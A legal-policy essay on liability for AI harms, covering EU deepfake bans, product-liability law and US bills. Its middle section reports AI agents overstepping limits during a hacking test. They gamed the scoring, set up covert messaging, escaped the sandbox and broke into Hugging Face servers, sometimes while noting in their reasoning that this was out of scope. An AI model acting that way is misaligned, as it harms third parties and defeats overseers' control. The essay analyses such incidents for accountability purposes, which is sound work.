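The difference makes sense for a misuse that everybody knows about. If foreseeability were the only test, nearly every general image generator that can depict real people would fail it, so in practice the outcome will depend on how easily people can reproduce the result and how good the safeguards are. Warnings help customers who want to avoid an accident, but they do almost nothing here, because the user wants the harmful result and the victim is not a customer and never sees them. The only useful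 duty is therefore to prevent the images. Euronews (2026) quotes Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, as saying that since lawmakers cannot enforce human behaviour, "we are going against the technology itself."

The ban on use applies only to a "deployer" that uses a system to make such content, and the Act defines deployers as professional users. Euronews's report that the ban covers users who exploit AI to make such content is therefore only partly right. A teenager who makes such an image of a classmate at home is probably outside the ban, which leaves the case to national criminal law. A deployer does not break the ban by using a poorly protected system for lawful work or by making a forbidden image by accident.

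The ban also does not cover some of the pictures made on X, namely realistic ones of partly undressed adults whose intimate parts are not visible and who are not engaged in sexually explicit activity. It may not protect a woman whom Grok depicted in a bikini without her consent, even if the picture is humiliating. She would have to rely on other laws, such as those on privacy and the right to one's image.

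For open-weight models, much depends on the meaning of "significant technical modification", which the regulation does not define. If adapting a model to depict one person is significant, the original developer is not responsible for the deepfake variants, and enforcement has to target whoever makes and shares them. If it is not significant, perhaps because it has become so easy, the developer needs safeguards that still work after the adaptation, which Hawkins and colleagues doubt anyone can build. The Commission's compute threshold for modifiers doesn't settle this, because it determines who is the provider of a model. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices don't settle it either, because they do not cover the new bans, as Latvijas Banka, the central bank of Latvia, points out. The ban also may not apply to a developer that publishes only weights, since it covers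 AI systems and the Act treats models separately.

The preamble says that a provider's duty to correct misuse should depend on how it released the system, and gives open-source releases as an example. Its discussion of prevention does not mention open-source releases, but it does require preventive measures to be reasonable for the particular system. This seems a sensible compromise with Kapoor and colleagues' argument. An open developer would have to do less after losing control of its model, but that loss would not excuse careless choices of data or a release without safeguards.

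EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, complains in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that lawmakers rushed the ban and used the wrong process, since the Act already had a procedure for reviewing its list of prohibitions. The ban's undefined terms give that complaint some weight. The speed is easier to defend, because the harm was already well documented and a review could have taken much longer. Still, a ban passed after millions of images had been made gives companies little reason to look for the next misuse before it becomes widely known.

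Enforcement against Grok should be simpler than in most supply chains. The AI Office will supervise any system built into a very large platform, so the same regulator can examine the model, the chatbot and X's role in running them. But the January images came long before the ban applied, so the investigations into them must rely on older laws.

It was always foreseeable how services built to make sexual deepfakes would be used, but the people who run them are hard to reach. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular websites of this kind were still accessible in the EU after the ban took effect. Benton's *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect* (2026) reports that the Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta what they are doing to keep such apps from spreading on their platforms. Like the campaigners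 who went to Amazon about AI toys, the Commission has turned to companies that can cut off access to a product whichever model it uses.

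## AI agents that acted outside their tasks in 2026

AI agents plan and carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision. A sexual deepfake is made because someone wants it, but an agent can do harm that nobody asked for, in a place where nobody put it. OpenAI's agents did this in July 2026 during a test of their hacking ability, so the company already knew that they might be dangerous.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

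In early July, OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, on tens of thousands of agents. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but some found a way to leave messages for one another. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that 1,200 agents used this message board. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, which runs a platform where people share AI models and data.

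Many of the agents that looked for ways to cheat had been given unsolvable tasks, which were in ExploitGym by accident. They soon worked out how to produce the right answers, but expected the scoring software to check how they had got them. METR concludes that the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the test never checked how agents got their answers, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

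The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. Some of them noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but took part anyway. As KQED put it, OpenAI had told the models to hack but not to "leave the building". Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected it to the test. Meanwhile, agents had gained administrator access to a computing cluster in OpenAI's own research systems.

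METR's account is the most independent one available, but OpenAI set the period that METR's three researchers could examine and could remove confidential details. They spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and those agents were often unreliable. The researchers did not examine how OpenAI had responded to earlier signs of trouble, so most of the evidence about what the company could have foreseen comes from OpenAI.

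### What OpenAI had already seen

Agents in a training run began leaving each other messages on 12 May. By 26 May some had reached the internet without permission, and around that time an internal team noticed both behaviours. Responders traced a security tool's alert on 27 June to agents in an ExploitGym run that were using an improvised message board, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of the internal service they had been using for messages. OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed the tests on 7 July. A day later, agents had built a new message board.

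OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know about the message board or realise why the messages mattered. The technical report acknowledges that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Calling this hindsight is a little generous to OpenAI, since some of its staff had the information at the time. The test in negligence law is what a careful company would have known, and a careful company would have made sure this information reached whoever decided to restart the tests.

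How foreseeable the attack was still depends on how generally one describes it. Anyone at OpenAI could have predicted that agents being tested for their hacking ability might break into a computer they were supposed to leave alone, though nobody could have predicted that 700 agents would attack a particular company to learn about a check that did not exist. Agents under test had already broken into a computer that was off limits by 5 July.

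Only OpenAI was in a position to foresee this. It had trained the models, chosen the test and built the environment. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI did not plan to release, so there was no customer to write a usage policy for. Hugging Face could expect hackers in general, but it could not know about the test.

OpenAI also traced the behaviour to its training. During a training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly tried to cheat in complicated ways, and the training rewarded them for it. They also rarely gave up. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks. These made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had a good reason to keep unsolved tasks, since solving one shows that a model has become more capable, but it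 could have given agents a way to report that a task was impossible.

It was reasonable for OpenAI to turn off the filter that refuses to help with hacking, because the filter would have made the test useless. However, according to the technical report, the guardrails in OpenAI's public products would have detected the attack as unsafe. OpenAI could have used a monitor that only alerts a person without spoiling the measurement, and the burden would have been very small compared with the damage that agents with these abilities could do.

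### California's claim that the attack was foreseeable

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public by promising secure test environments and close monitoring, a claim similar to those in the suits eight other states brought in October. The state wants penalties and changes to OpenAI's practices. Any compensation for Hugging Face would have to come from a separate claim.

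According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The opening of the complaint does not state how many of these incidents came before July, and only those could have warned OpenAI about the attack. It also does not give the total number of tests, so readers cannot work out from it how often agents escaped.

The two sides disagree about how OpenAI learned of the attack. The complaint says that, by OpenAI's own account, it found out from Hugging Face. According to the technical report, an OpenAI alert on 19 July started the investigation, and OpenAI told Hugging Face about the connection the next day. Hugging Face had publicly announced the intrusion on 16 July, so even in OpenAI's version, Hugging Face noticed it first.

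OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026). It may be unfair to sue only one company over a problem the whole industry shares, but the statement comes close to conceding that the problem was foreseeable. It could help OpenAI more on the question of breach, if it shows that other developers took no greater care. However, courts do not always accept an industry's custom as a defence, and they rejected it in the case of the tugboats without radios.

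### When somebody else runs the test

OpenAI was testing its own models. Responsibility would be harder to assign if an outside organisation ran the test. For example, it might run a developer's model with internet access on and the safeguards against hacking off, and the model might attack a real software project unrelated to the test.

The testing body could have prevented this more easily, by disconnecting the model from the internet. Its job is to look for dangerous behaviour, it knows the safeguards are off, and it should expect a model to use any connection it has.

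But the testing body did not create the model's tendency to attack, and the developer's customers could encounter it in ordinary work, though normally with safeguards on. The developer may also know more than the testing body does. If agents had already acted outside their tasks during the developer's training runs, as OpenAI's had by May, the developer should have disclosed that before handing the model over.

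### Abungu's argument about unpredictability

Abungu argues that AI agents are hard to predict because of decisions their developers made. Developers prefer designs that perform well to designs that people can interpret, and they choose to let agents act without supervision. He calls these decisions "abstraction choices". When an agent injures somebody, its developer will probably claim not to have foreseen it, but Abungu thinks it would be inequitable for developers to avoid liability by pointing to unpredictability that they engineered.

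He focuses mainly on the US states where foreseeability is still part of duty. He would have judges there consider only broad categories of harm, and accept as foreseeable that an autonomous agent may physically injure people through misuse, malfunction or misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what people intended. Courts would leave the details of what happened to the questions of breach and proximate cause.

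In one of his examples, an agent that schedules operations at a hospital wrongly gives a heart patient low priority, and the patient dies. Under his proposal, the developer could not get the case dismissed by showing that it had never imagined this error. The patient's family would still have to prove that a careful developer would have acted differently, and that the death came from the risk that made the developer's conduct careless.

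Misuse, malfunction and misalignment cover practically every way an agent could hurt someone, so a court would find nearly every harm foreseeable at the duty stage. This matters less than it seems to, because the Third Restatement already takes foreseeability out of duty, and Abungu's proposal would bring the remaining states closer to a rule that others have. A developer would also still win if it had taken every precaution worth taking. The main drawback is that more cases would reach a jury, so developers who had done nothing wrong would pay more to defend themselves or would settle. OpenAI can afford that more easily than a small firm that built an agent on someone else's model.

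Abungu also limits the proposal to personal injury under US negligence law, which leaves out purely financial loss. It applies only to the two most autonomous levels on a five-level scale, where a person sets the goal but the agent decides how and when to pursue it, or where the agent needs no human direction. He also wants no liability for truly outlandish harms. These limits answer much of the objection. But they also exclude the attack on Hugging Face, which harmed the company's data and security but caused no reported physical injury.

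The break-in partly supports Abungu's argument about design choices. OpenAI itself attributes the break-in to things it did, such as rewarding agents that cheated and running the tests without its usual guardrails. His claim that developers choose opacity is weaker. He acknowledges that research into how these models work has a long way to go, so a developer can't currently choose an equally capable model that is easy to understand. It can still give the agent less access or choose not to build it.

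OpenAI's agents wrote out their plans in words, so opacity was not the main problem there. When OpenAI later used AI monitors to search the written reasoning from training, it found the same kinds of misbehaviour, which it could have looked for earlier. Abungu's case would be stronger if it relied less on whether developers can interpret their models and more on how closely they monitor them.

### A purpose that nobody chose

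Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, whoever gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose takes on the provider's duties, which assumes that somebody decided on the purpose. Schnurr imagines a supplier that adds planning and the use of outside tools to its chat system. After a company connects the system to its internal software, it might start contributing to high-risk work even though nobody deployed it for that. He thinks Article 25 is "not well-suited" to systems whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour, and that regulators may need to explain who is responsible.

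A manager might ask an agent to clear a crowded inbox in the HR department. The agent ranks the job applicants in it and sends rejections to the bottom half. The supplier's terms exclude recruitment, and the manager only wanted the inbox cleared. If a regulator decides that the company changed the system's purpose by giving it the inbox, every company that connects an agent to its email risks becoming a provider. If the regulator decides otherwise, nobody had a duty under the high-risk rules to consider how the agent would treat applicants. The company did decide what the agent could open and whether it could send messages. A rule based on that decision would fit agents better than one based on purpose.

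The Act is also unclear about tests that go wrong. It exempts research, testing and development that take place before a system or model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Schnurr finds this boundary uncertain even when companies deliberately show unreleased models to outside users. OpenAI had planned an isolated test, but its agents took it into the real world, and it is hard to say whether the exemption would still apply. If it did, the Act's duties might never have applied to the research prototype that drove the attack.

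### Who can still claim to be surprised

OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot" for itself and the world, and predicted that many other models, including open-source ones, would soon have similar abilities. A plaintiff could quote that warning against OpenAI and its competitors. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that Anthropic and Meta later admitted that their systems had misbehaved. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies. A large developer that now runs hacking tests without close monitoring will find it very hard to claim that it did not expect an agent to get out.

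Four advocacy groups are already using this record in court. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, filed against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, lists an attempt to hack a university's digital library, unauthorised access to an Australian government health database, and a false report to the Philadelphia police. It also quotes the companies' leaders on the risk that AI will cause a catastrophe. The incidents are much better evidence of foreseeability than the quotations, because worrying about human extinction is not the same as foreseeing a false police report, just as banning all illegal uses is not the same as foreseeing every crime.

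Ramakrishnan's worry that liability discourages disclosure also applies to published incidents. METR admits that it had this in mind while drafting and editing its report, because it did not want to discourage developers from inviting outsiders in, though it stands by its conclusions. It wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigations. If logging stays voluntary, the most open companies will supply the most evidence against themselves. A legal duty to report would remove much of that disadvantage. California's complaint accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about, so a court may have to decide how much a company can withhold.

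Published incidents are weaker evidence of what the companies that build on these models should have foreseen. A bank's security staff should probably have read OpenAI's report by now. A dental practice whose booking agent starts writing to another practice's patients probably hasn't read it, and a court would be unlikely to expect it to. The agent's supplier has a much weaker excuse, and some newer liability statutes would prevent both the practice and the supplier from arguing that the AI had acted alone.

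## Liability statutes: the EU Product Liability Directive and the US bills

California has had one such statute since January 2026, and members of Congress have proposed broader ones. The EU has gone furthest. Its directive lets an injured person claim compensation without proving that any company was careless, so a company may have to pay even if it took every reasonable precaution. Foreseeability still matters under these laws because it helps decide what counts as a defect and which company in the supply chain is liable for it.

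### What the EU Directive covers

The European Parliament and Council's new Product Liability Directive, *Liability for defective products* (2024), replaces a 1985 law. It applies to products that reach the EU market from 9 December 2026, a date that the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) brought forward by one day. Member states have until the same date to write it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, and with few exceptions they can't make it stricter or more lenient. The European Commission has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to sue for negligence, so negligence claims in Europe have to rely on national law.

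Older products stay under the 1985 law. Existing chatbots may not stay under it for long, because a software update that substantially modifies a product makes it count as new from the day of the update.

The Directive treats software as a product whether it runs on a phone or in the cloud, and treats the providers of AI systems as manufacturers. That removes one defence OpenAI has raised in San Francisco, where it calls ChatGPT a service. However, the preamble excludes "information", such as the content of e-books and media files, and a company that faces a claim over dangerous advice will probably argue that its chatbot supplied only information. The better argument is that a chatbot composes its reply by running, and the preamble also recognises that software can cause damage "through its execution". No court has ruled on this yet, and if the companies win, the Directive will do little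 for people whom chatbots have harmed.

Only individuals can claim under the Directive, and only for death, injury, damaged property or lost data. Injury includes medically recognised psychological harm. The Directive excludes property used only for work and any data used for work, even if the data is also used privately. The hypothetical patient who took her weekly tablet every day could claim. Hugging Face could not, because it is a company. A job applicant whom a recruiting tool had unfairly rejected could not claim either, since discrimination and purely financial loss do not trigger liability by themselves.

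### Defects and foreseeable use

Under the EU directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, the product's reasonably foreseeable use, the needs of the people it is meant for, and any ability to keep learning. Foreseeable use includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", and the preamble gives the behaviour of children as an example. A child asking a talking toy bear an odd question clearly counts as foreseeable use. Criminal use probably doesn't, because another part of the preamble describes foreseeable use as the result of lawful and readily predictable behaviour.

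Under this test, the use must be foreseeable, but the particular error need not be. The patient's lawyers could easily show that people predictably ask a clinic's chat service about their tablets, and they would not have to show that anyone could have predicted a confusion between "weekly" and "daily". According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should also remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Abungu wants American judges to reach a similar result in negligence cases by describing harms broadly.

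Warnings also count for less under the Directive than in American tort law. A court considers them, but a manufacturer can't make a defective product safe by listing everything that might go wrong. A notice that a chatbot can make mistakes would therefore not defeat a claim on its own.

The safety the public can expect from a language model is hard to define, because every model makes some errors. Suppose a medical chat service gets one dose in 100,000 wrong, and pharmacists get one in 10,000 wrong. If the public can expect only what a pharmacist offers, the service isn't defective and an injured patient gets no compensation. But if the public can expect a machine never to get a dose wrong, every such error is a defect. The Directive does not choose between these standards, although it sets higher expectations for products that are especially dangerous when they fail. The choice will affect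 many people at once, because a court can treat a product as defective if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective, and everyone who uses the same version of a hosted model is in effect using the same series.

### Which company answers for the defect

The manufacturer of the finished product is liable for the whole product, including defective components that it integrated or allowed others to integrate. The maker of a defective component is also liable if the component made the product defective. A licensed model fits the definition of a component, which includes intangible items and digital services that a product needs to work. The clinic's patient could therefore sue the software firm and the developer together, but she would have to show that the developer's model was itself defective.

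Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it to others also becomes a manufacturer. Product safety rules usually determine which changes are substantial. If they set no threshold, a change is substantial when it both alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment, and changes or increases the danger.

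This gives manufacturers an incentive to anticipate fewer uses of their products. A customer who adapts a product for medical use may not become a manufacturer if the original manufacturer's risk assessment anticipated that use, but probably does if the assessment never mentioned medicine. The original manufacturer then has someone to share its liability. This benefit is limited, since the original manufacturer is still liable for defects in what it supplied, but the incentive conflicts with the AI Act's attempt to make providers look for foreseeable misuse.

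A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product left its hands. It cannot use that defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within its control, and being able to supply updates counts as control. If a developer updated a hosted model and the new version began to confuse doses, the developer could not avoid liability by arguing that the model was sound when the clinic licensed it.

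For products from outside the EU, an injured person can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. If neither exists, the company that stores and ships the product is liable. If FoloToy, the Singapore company behind the talking bear, sold a defective bear in Europe, one of these companies could have to pay for harm caused by what the bear told a child, even if it had never heard of the model inside. Shops and online marketplaces become liable only if no responsible company in the EU can be found and they fail to identify one, or their own supplier, within a month of a request. For a marketplace, consumers must also have reasonably thought that it was the seller.

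### Proof and defences

The injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Most people would find that nearly impossible if they had to explain how a language model works, so the Directive makes it easier. Someone with a plausible claim can get a court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product did not meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of damage, or obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The company can try to rebut each presumption.

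These rules should give companies less reason to limit their logs, because missing evidence may now count against them. Once the AI Act's postponed rules on high-risk systems apply, a provider that skipped the required risk management could face a presumption of defect under the Directive as well as a fine. Until then, claimants will have fewer violations to cite.

The most important defence for AI companies is to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The test uses the most advanced knowledge accessible, so a small firm can't defend itself by saying it hadn't read the research. The test also includes knowledge that becomes available while the company still controls the product.

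Researchers reported in February 2025 that training a model on insecure code can make it hostile on unrelated subjects. If the Directive had applied in 2024, a firm that trained a hosted model this way might have had a good defence for harm that occurred that year. Once the finding was public, the firm would have had to fix the model or be liable for further harm. Member states can remove the defence for specific types of product, which could include some AI systems, if they can justify doing so in the public interest.

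A component maker has a defence if the defect comes from the design of the finished product or from instructions that the product's manufacturer gave the component maker. A modifier has one if the defect lies in a part that the modification didn't affect. For a fine-tuned model, both defences depend on comparing the original with the modified version, as Hacker and Holweg suggest. But it may be hard to say which "part" of a model fine-tuning didn't affect, because training can change almost every parameter.

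### Paying together

When two or more companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can recover the whole amount from any of them. That company can then try to recover a share from the others. This protects the injured person if one of the companies goes bankrupt, and it puts pressure on the richest company in the chain.

Under the EU Product Liability Directive, a company's liability to an injured person isn't reduced because a third party also contributed to the harm. The preamble gives the example of a hacker who exploits a security weakness that made the product less safe than the public could expect. Developers can therefore be liable for harm that others helped cause, but only if the product was defective to begin with. If a model has reasonable safeguards and a determined criminal still gets past them, it may not be defective.

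The injured person's own carelessness can reduce compensation. If the patient had ignored a clear instruction on her tablet box, a court might reduce her award. The rule covers the fault of the injured person and of anyone for whom that person is responsible. A child isn't responsible for her parents, so a company would have trouble reducing her compensation by blaming them for leaving her alone with its product.

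Under the Directive, companies cannot use contracts to limit their liability to injured people, but they are mostly free to agree among themselves who bears the cost. Meta's licence for its Llama models, which requires users to cover claims against Meta, would not stop an injured patient from suing Meta, but it might let Meta recover the money from a much smaller company. The Directive mentions one kind of waiver, in which a small software maker's customer agrees not to pursue it for a defective component. This helps a start-up that supplies a large manufacturer, but not one that builds on a large developer's model.

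### The open-source exclusion

The Directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A business that builds such software into its product is liable for defects in the software, and the software's developers are not. A company that launches a transcription tool in 2027 built on a freely available speech model would therefore be liable for words the model invented, even if the model's developers had warned about them.

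It is less clear when an open-weight model qualifies for the Directive's open-source exemption. The preamble describes free and open-source software as software that anyone can run, copy, study, change and share, so a model whose licence forbids certain uses may not meet that description. Releases by non-profit organisations normally fall outside commercial activity. But the Directive covers products that companies supply free in the course of business, so a large company that releases a free model to attract customers to its paid services could still be liable.

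### California's ban on blaming the AI

California's governor approved the state legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) in October 2025. Under the resulting section, as published in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, no defendant that developed, modified or used AI may argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. These defendants may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

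According to an analysis for the California Legislature, defendants whose AI misdiagnosed a patient might argue that they aren't liable because the system acted independently. Courts sometimes accept a similar argument when a separate force, such as a stranger's crime, breaks the link between carelessness and injury. The statute bars companies from arguing that their own software broke that link.

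California's AB 316 bars defendants from pleading that the AI acted by itself, but it explicitly lets them argue about foreseeability. A developer can therefore still plead that nobody could have expected the AI's action, which is almost the same argument. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) describes AI as able to behave in ways that neither developers nor deployers can foresee, which makes it hard for courts to apply the usual rules. The statute will probably help most in simple cases. If a dental practice's booking agent writes to strangers, the practice and the agent's supplier can still blame each other, but neither can plead that the agent acted by itself.

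The state's labour federation supported the bill, while the technology industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)*.

### The AI LEAD Act

In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act, a federal bill that would let people sue AI companies in federal court under product liability rules. The website wtfvote.us lists no action on the bill since it went to the Senate Judiciary Committee, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

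Under the *AI LEAD Act*, a 2025 U.S. Senate bill, a developer would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings or a broken promise about its product. It would also be strictly liable, even if it took all possible care, if its product was defective and unreasonably dangerous "when used or misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner". The definition of design includes unexpected skills and behaviours, so a developer couldn't treat those as outside its product. The bill covers financial, reputational and emotional harm as well as injury, a much broader range than the EU Directive covers.

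The developer is not strictly liable for harm caused solely by a substantial modification, meaning a deliberate change by a deployer that the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated, and that changes the product's purpose, design or manner of use. A deployer that makes such a change, or intentionally misuses the product against its intended use, is liable as if it were the developer. A court must dismiss any other deployer from the case on request if the developer is a party and can pay. If the developer is bankrupt or out of reach, the deployer is liable in its place and can try to recover the money later.

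The bill is easier to apply to two companies than to a longer chain. It defines a developer as anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system, and it allows an AI system to be part of other software. A firm that builds an app on someone else's model could therefore be both the model's deployer and the app's developer. The bill doesn't specify which role counts when the firm and the model's developer are both defendants, which could decide whether a court dismisses the firm from the case.

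The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies* lists the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, and the Social Media Victims Law Center as supporters of the bill. Lawyers who bring such claims would benefit from it. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that the bill would set back American AI and the economy. The National Law Review raises a narrower concern, that it may be unfair to apply the bill to harm that happened before it became law. That is a good objection to a statute meant to change how companies behave, since they can't take precautions against harm that has already happened.

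### The Future of Life Institute's template

Tsalidis drafted the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, the Future of Life Institute's template for state legislatures. It has no legal force until a state adopts it. It covers models that can work across several domains and could cause death, serious injury or major disruption if they ran without meaningful human control.

The template makes the model's developer the manufacturer by default. To avoid this, the developer must prove that someone else substantially altered the model in a way that it could not reasonably have foreseen, and that the alteration caused the harm. Routine fine-tuning, prompts, ordinary configuration and any change that the developer should have known its release would enable do not count as substantial. Given the research on fine-tuning, a developer that publishes its weights would find it very hard to prove that it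 could not reasonably have foreseen someone removing the safety training.

The claimant would still have to show that the model was defective under the state's existing law. Courts would consider whether the developer had tested the model, guarded against foreseeable misuse and told customers about known limitations. If the developer couldn't produce the records it was required to keep for six years, the court may infer that they would have counted against it. Everyone in the chain whose conduct helped cause the harm would be jointly liable. Courts would divide the cost by weighing each company's part in causing the harm and its access to information about the model.

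The template also cancels any contract clause that makes a smaller company cover the developer's liability. This is probably its most important difference from the EU Directive, because such clauses could otherwise undo the scheme after the victim has been paid. The draft's stated reason is that developers shift liability to companies with little ability to test the model. The rule's weakness is that it gives downstream companies less reason to be careful about ordinary changes. A firm that turns off a safeguard through a documented setting still shares the liability, but the developer has to defend a choice it didn't make.

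### The proposal on rogue agents

At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026 about AI agents that hack into other systems, Hawley promoted a bill he was preparing with Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat. He argued that if an agent crashes a hospital's emergency room, "it's the people who made it who should be responsible", as quoted in Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

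The proposed AI Agent Accountability Act would amend the main US federal law against hacking. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how the bill divides responsibility. A company or person operating an agent would be liable if they knew it would recklessly cause hacking damage. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and had not put reasonable safeguards in place. Both could face criminal as well as civil liability. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported on 1 October that the senators had introduced the bill, but LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, reported a day later that they planned to.

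The test for developers depends on whether they should have foreseen the model's ability to hack, not the attack itself, which avoids the old dispute over how to describe a harm. OpenAI could not have denied knowing about that ability in July, because it was measuring it. But most capable models can now hack to some degree, so nearly every large developer would meet this part of the test, and cases would depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable. That standard is close to ordinary negligence, but with prison as a possible penalty.

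Criminal law usually requires intent, which is hard to find when an agent breaks in on its own. Paul Ohm, a law professor who testified at the hearing, made this point and proposed strict liability for developers and deployers when an AI-related cyber incident causes serious injury or death. He also suggested letting victims sue under the hacking law. Most of Hawley's fellow Republicans on the subcommittee were more worried about falling behind China. The day before the hearing, the White House had announced voluntary safety commitments by AI companies, which President Trump called "morally binding".

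### Attempts to limit liability

Developers can also seek protection through federal law. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Senate negotiators were discussing a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models, but that their draft would also override state AI laws. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the commerce secretary might be able to ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps.

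Depending on its final wording, such a law could displace California's statute and any state's version of the template, which would protect developers even if the law didn't mention lawsuits by victims. A duty that only a regulator can enforce would prevent some harm, but it would not compensate victims. The AI LEAD Act, by contrast, lets states keep stronger protections and bans contracts that unreasonably limit liability.

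The CLAIM Act, a draft bill by Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would instead make it easier for third parties to sue developers for harm caused by AI agents (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). This would help, for example, someone whose accounts an agent had damaged but who had no contract with anyone in the chain.

### A tutoring app with the filter turned down

Suppose a small company sells a homework app for 10- to 13-year-olds that runs on a model hosted and licensed by a large developer. The developer lets customers set how strictly the model blocks dangerous content. The app maker lowers this setting from "high" to "low" because the filter keeps rejecting chemistry questions. A 12-year-old asks how to make a stronger cleaner for a school project, and the app tells her to mix two household products that together release a toxic gas. She is badly hurt, and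 her losses come to 100,000 euros or dollars.

Under the EU Directive, the app maker almost certainly has to pay. The child's parents have to show what the app told her, that she was injured and that the advice caused the injury. An app for children that gives such advice lacks the safety the public can expect, and a court could well treat the answer as an obvious malfunction. It doesn't matter whether the app maker tested the lower setting carefully. Nor can it argue that the state of knowledge at the time made the defect impossible to discover, because anyone could have found it by asking the app a few questions.

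The developer's liability is less certain. The parents can argue that a model which tells a child to make toxic gas is defective at any setting. The developer will reply that the defect came from the design of the app, because the app maker chose a setting unsuitable for children. That reply is strong if the developer explained in its documentation what "low" allowed, and weak if it promised there that the model would still block instructions like these. If both companies are liable, the girl can collect all 100,000 from the developer even if the app maker is bankrupt. If only a bankrupt app maker is liable, she may get nothing, unless her country has a compensation scheme.

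The result could be very different under the AI LEAD Act. The developer offered the setting, so changing it was probably authorised and not a substantial modification. If the developer's terms allow products for children, the app maker may be an ordinary deployer, and the court must dismiss the claim against it as long as the developer can pay. The parents then have to prove that the model was defective and unreasonably dangerous when the developer supplied it. The developer will point out that it supplied the model with the filter on "high". If a jury accepts that argument, the family could lose against the developer after the court has dismissed the claim against the app maker.

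The family can avoid this by arguing that the app maker is the developer of the app. They would also do better if the model developer's terms had banned products for children, because the app maker would then have intentionally misused the model. If a court blamed the app maker for 70 percent of the harm and the model developer for 30 percent, the bill would make each liable only for its own share. With the app maker bankrupt, the girl would probably recover 30,000.

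If the model is powerful enough for the template to cover it, the developer can't avoid liability by blaming the app maker's filter setting, because ordinary configuration isn't a substantial alteration. The parents have to prove that the model was defective, and they can use the developer's test records, or the lack of them, as evidence. If they succeed, the developer and the app maker are jointly liable, and the girl can recover all 100,000 from the developer. The developer can then seek a share from the app maker that reflects its decision to turn down the filter, but it can't use a contract to make the app maker pay everything. If the parents can't show that the model itself was defective, they have to sue the app maker under the state's ordinary law.

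California's statute changes little here, because the parents would still have to prove their case under existing tort law. It would only stop both companies from arguing that the model produced the answer autonomously.

### The argument over strict liability

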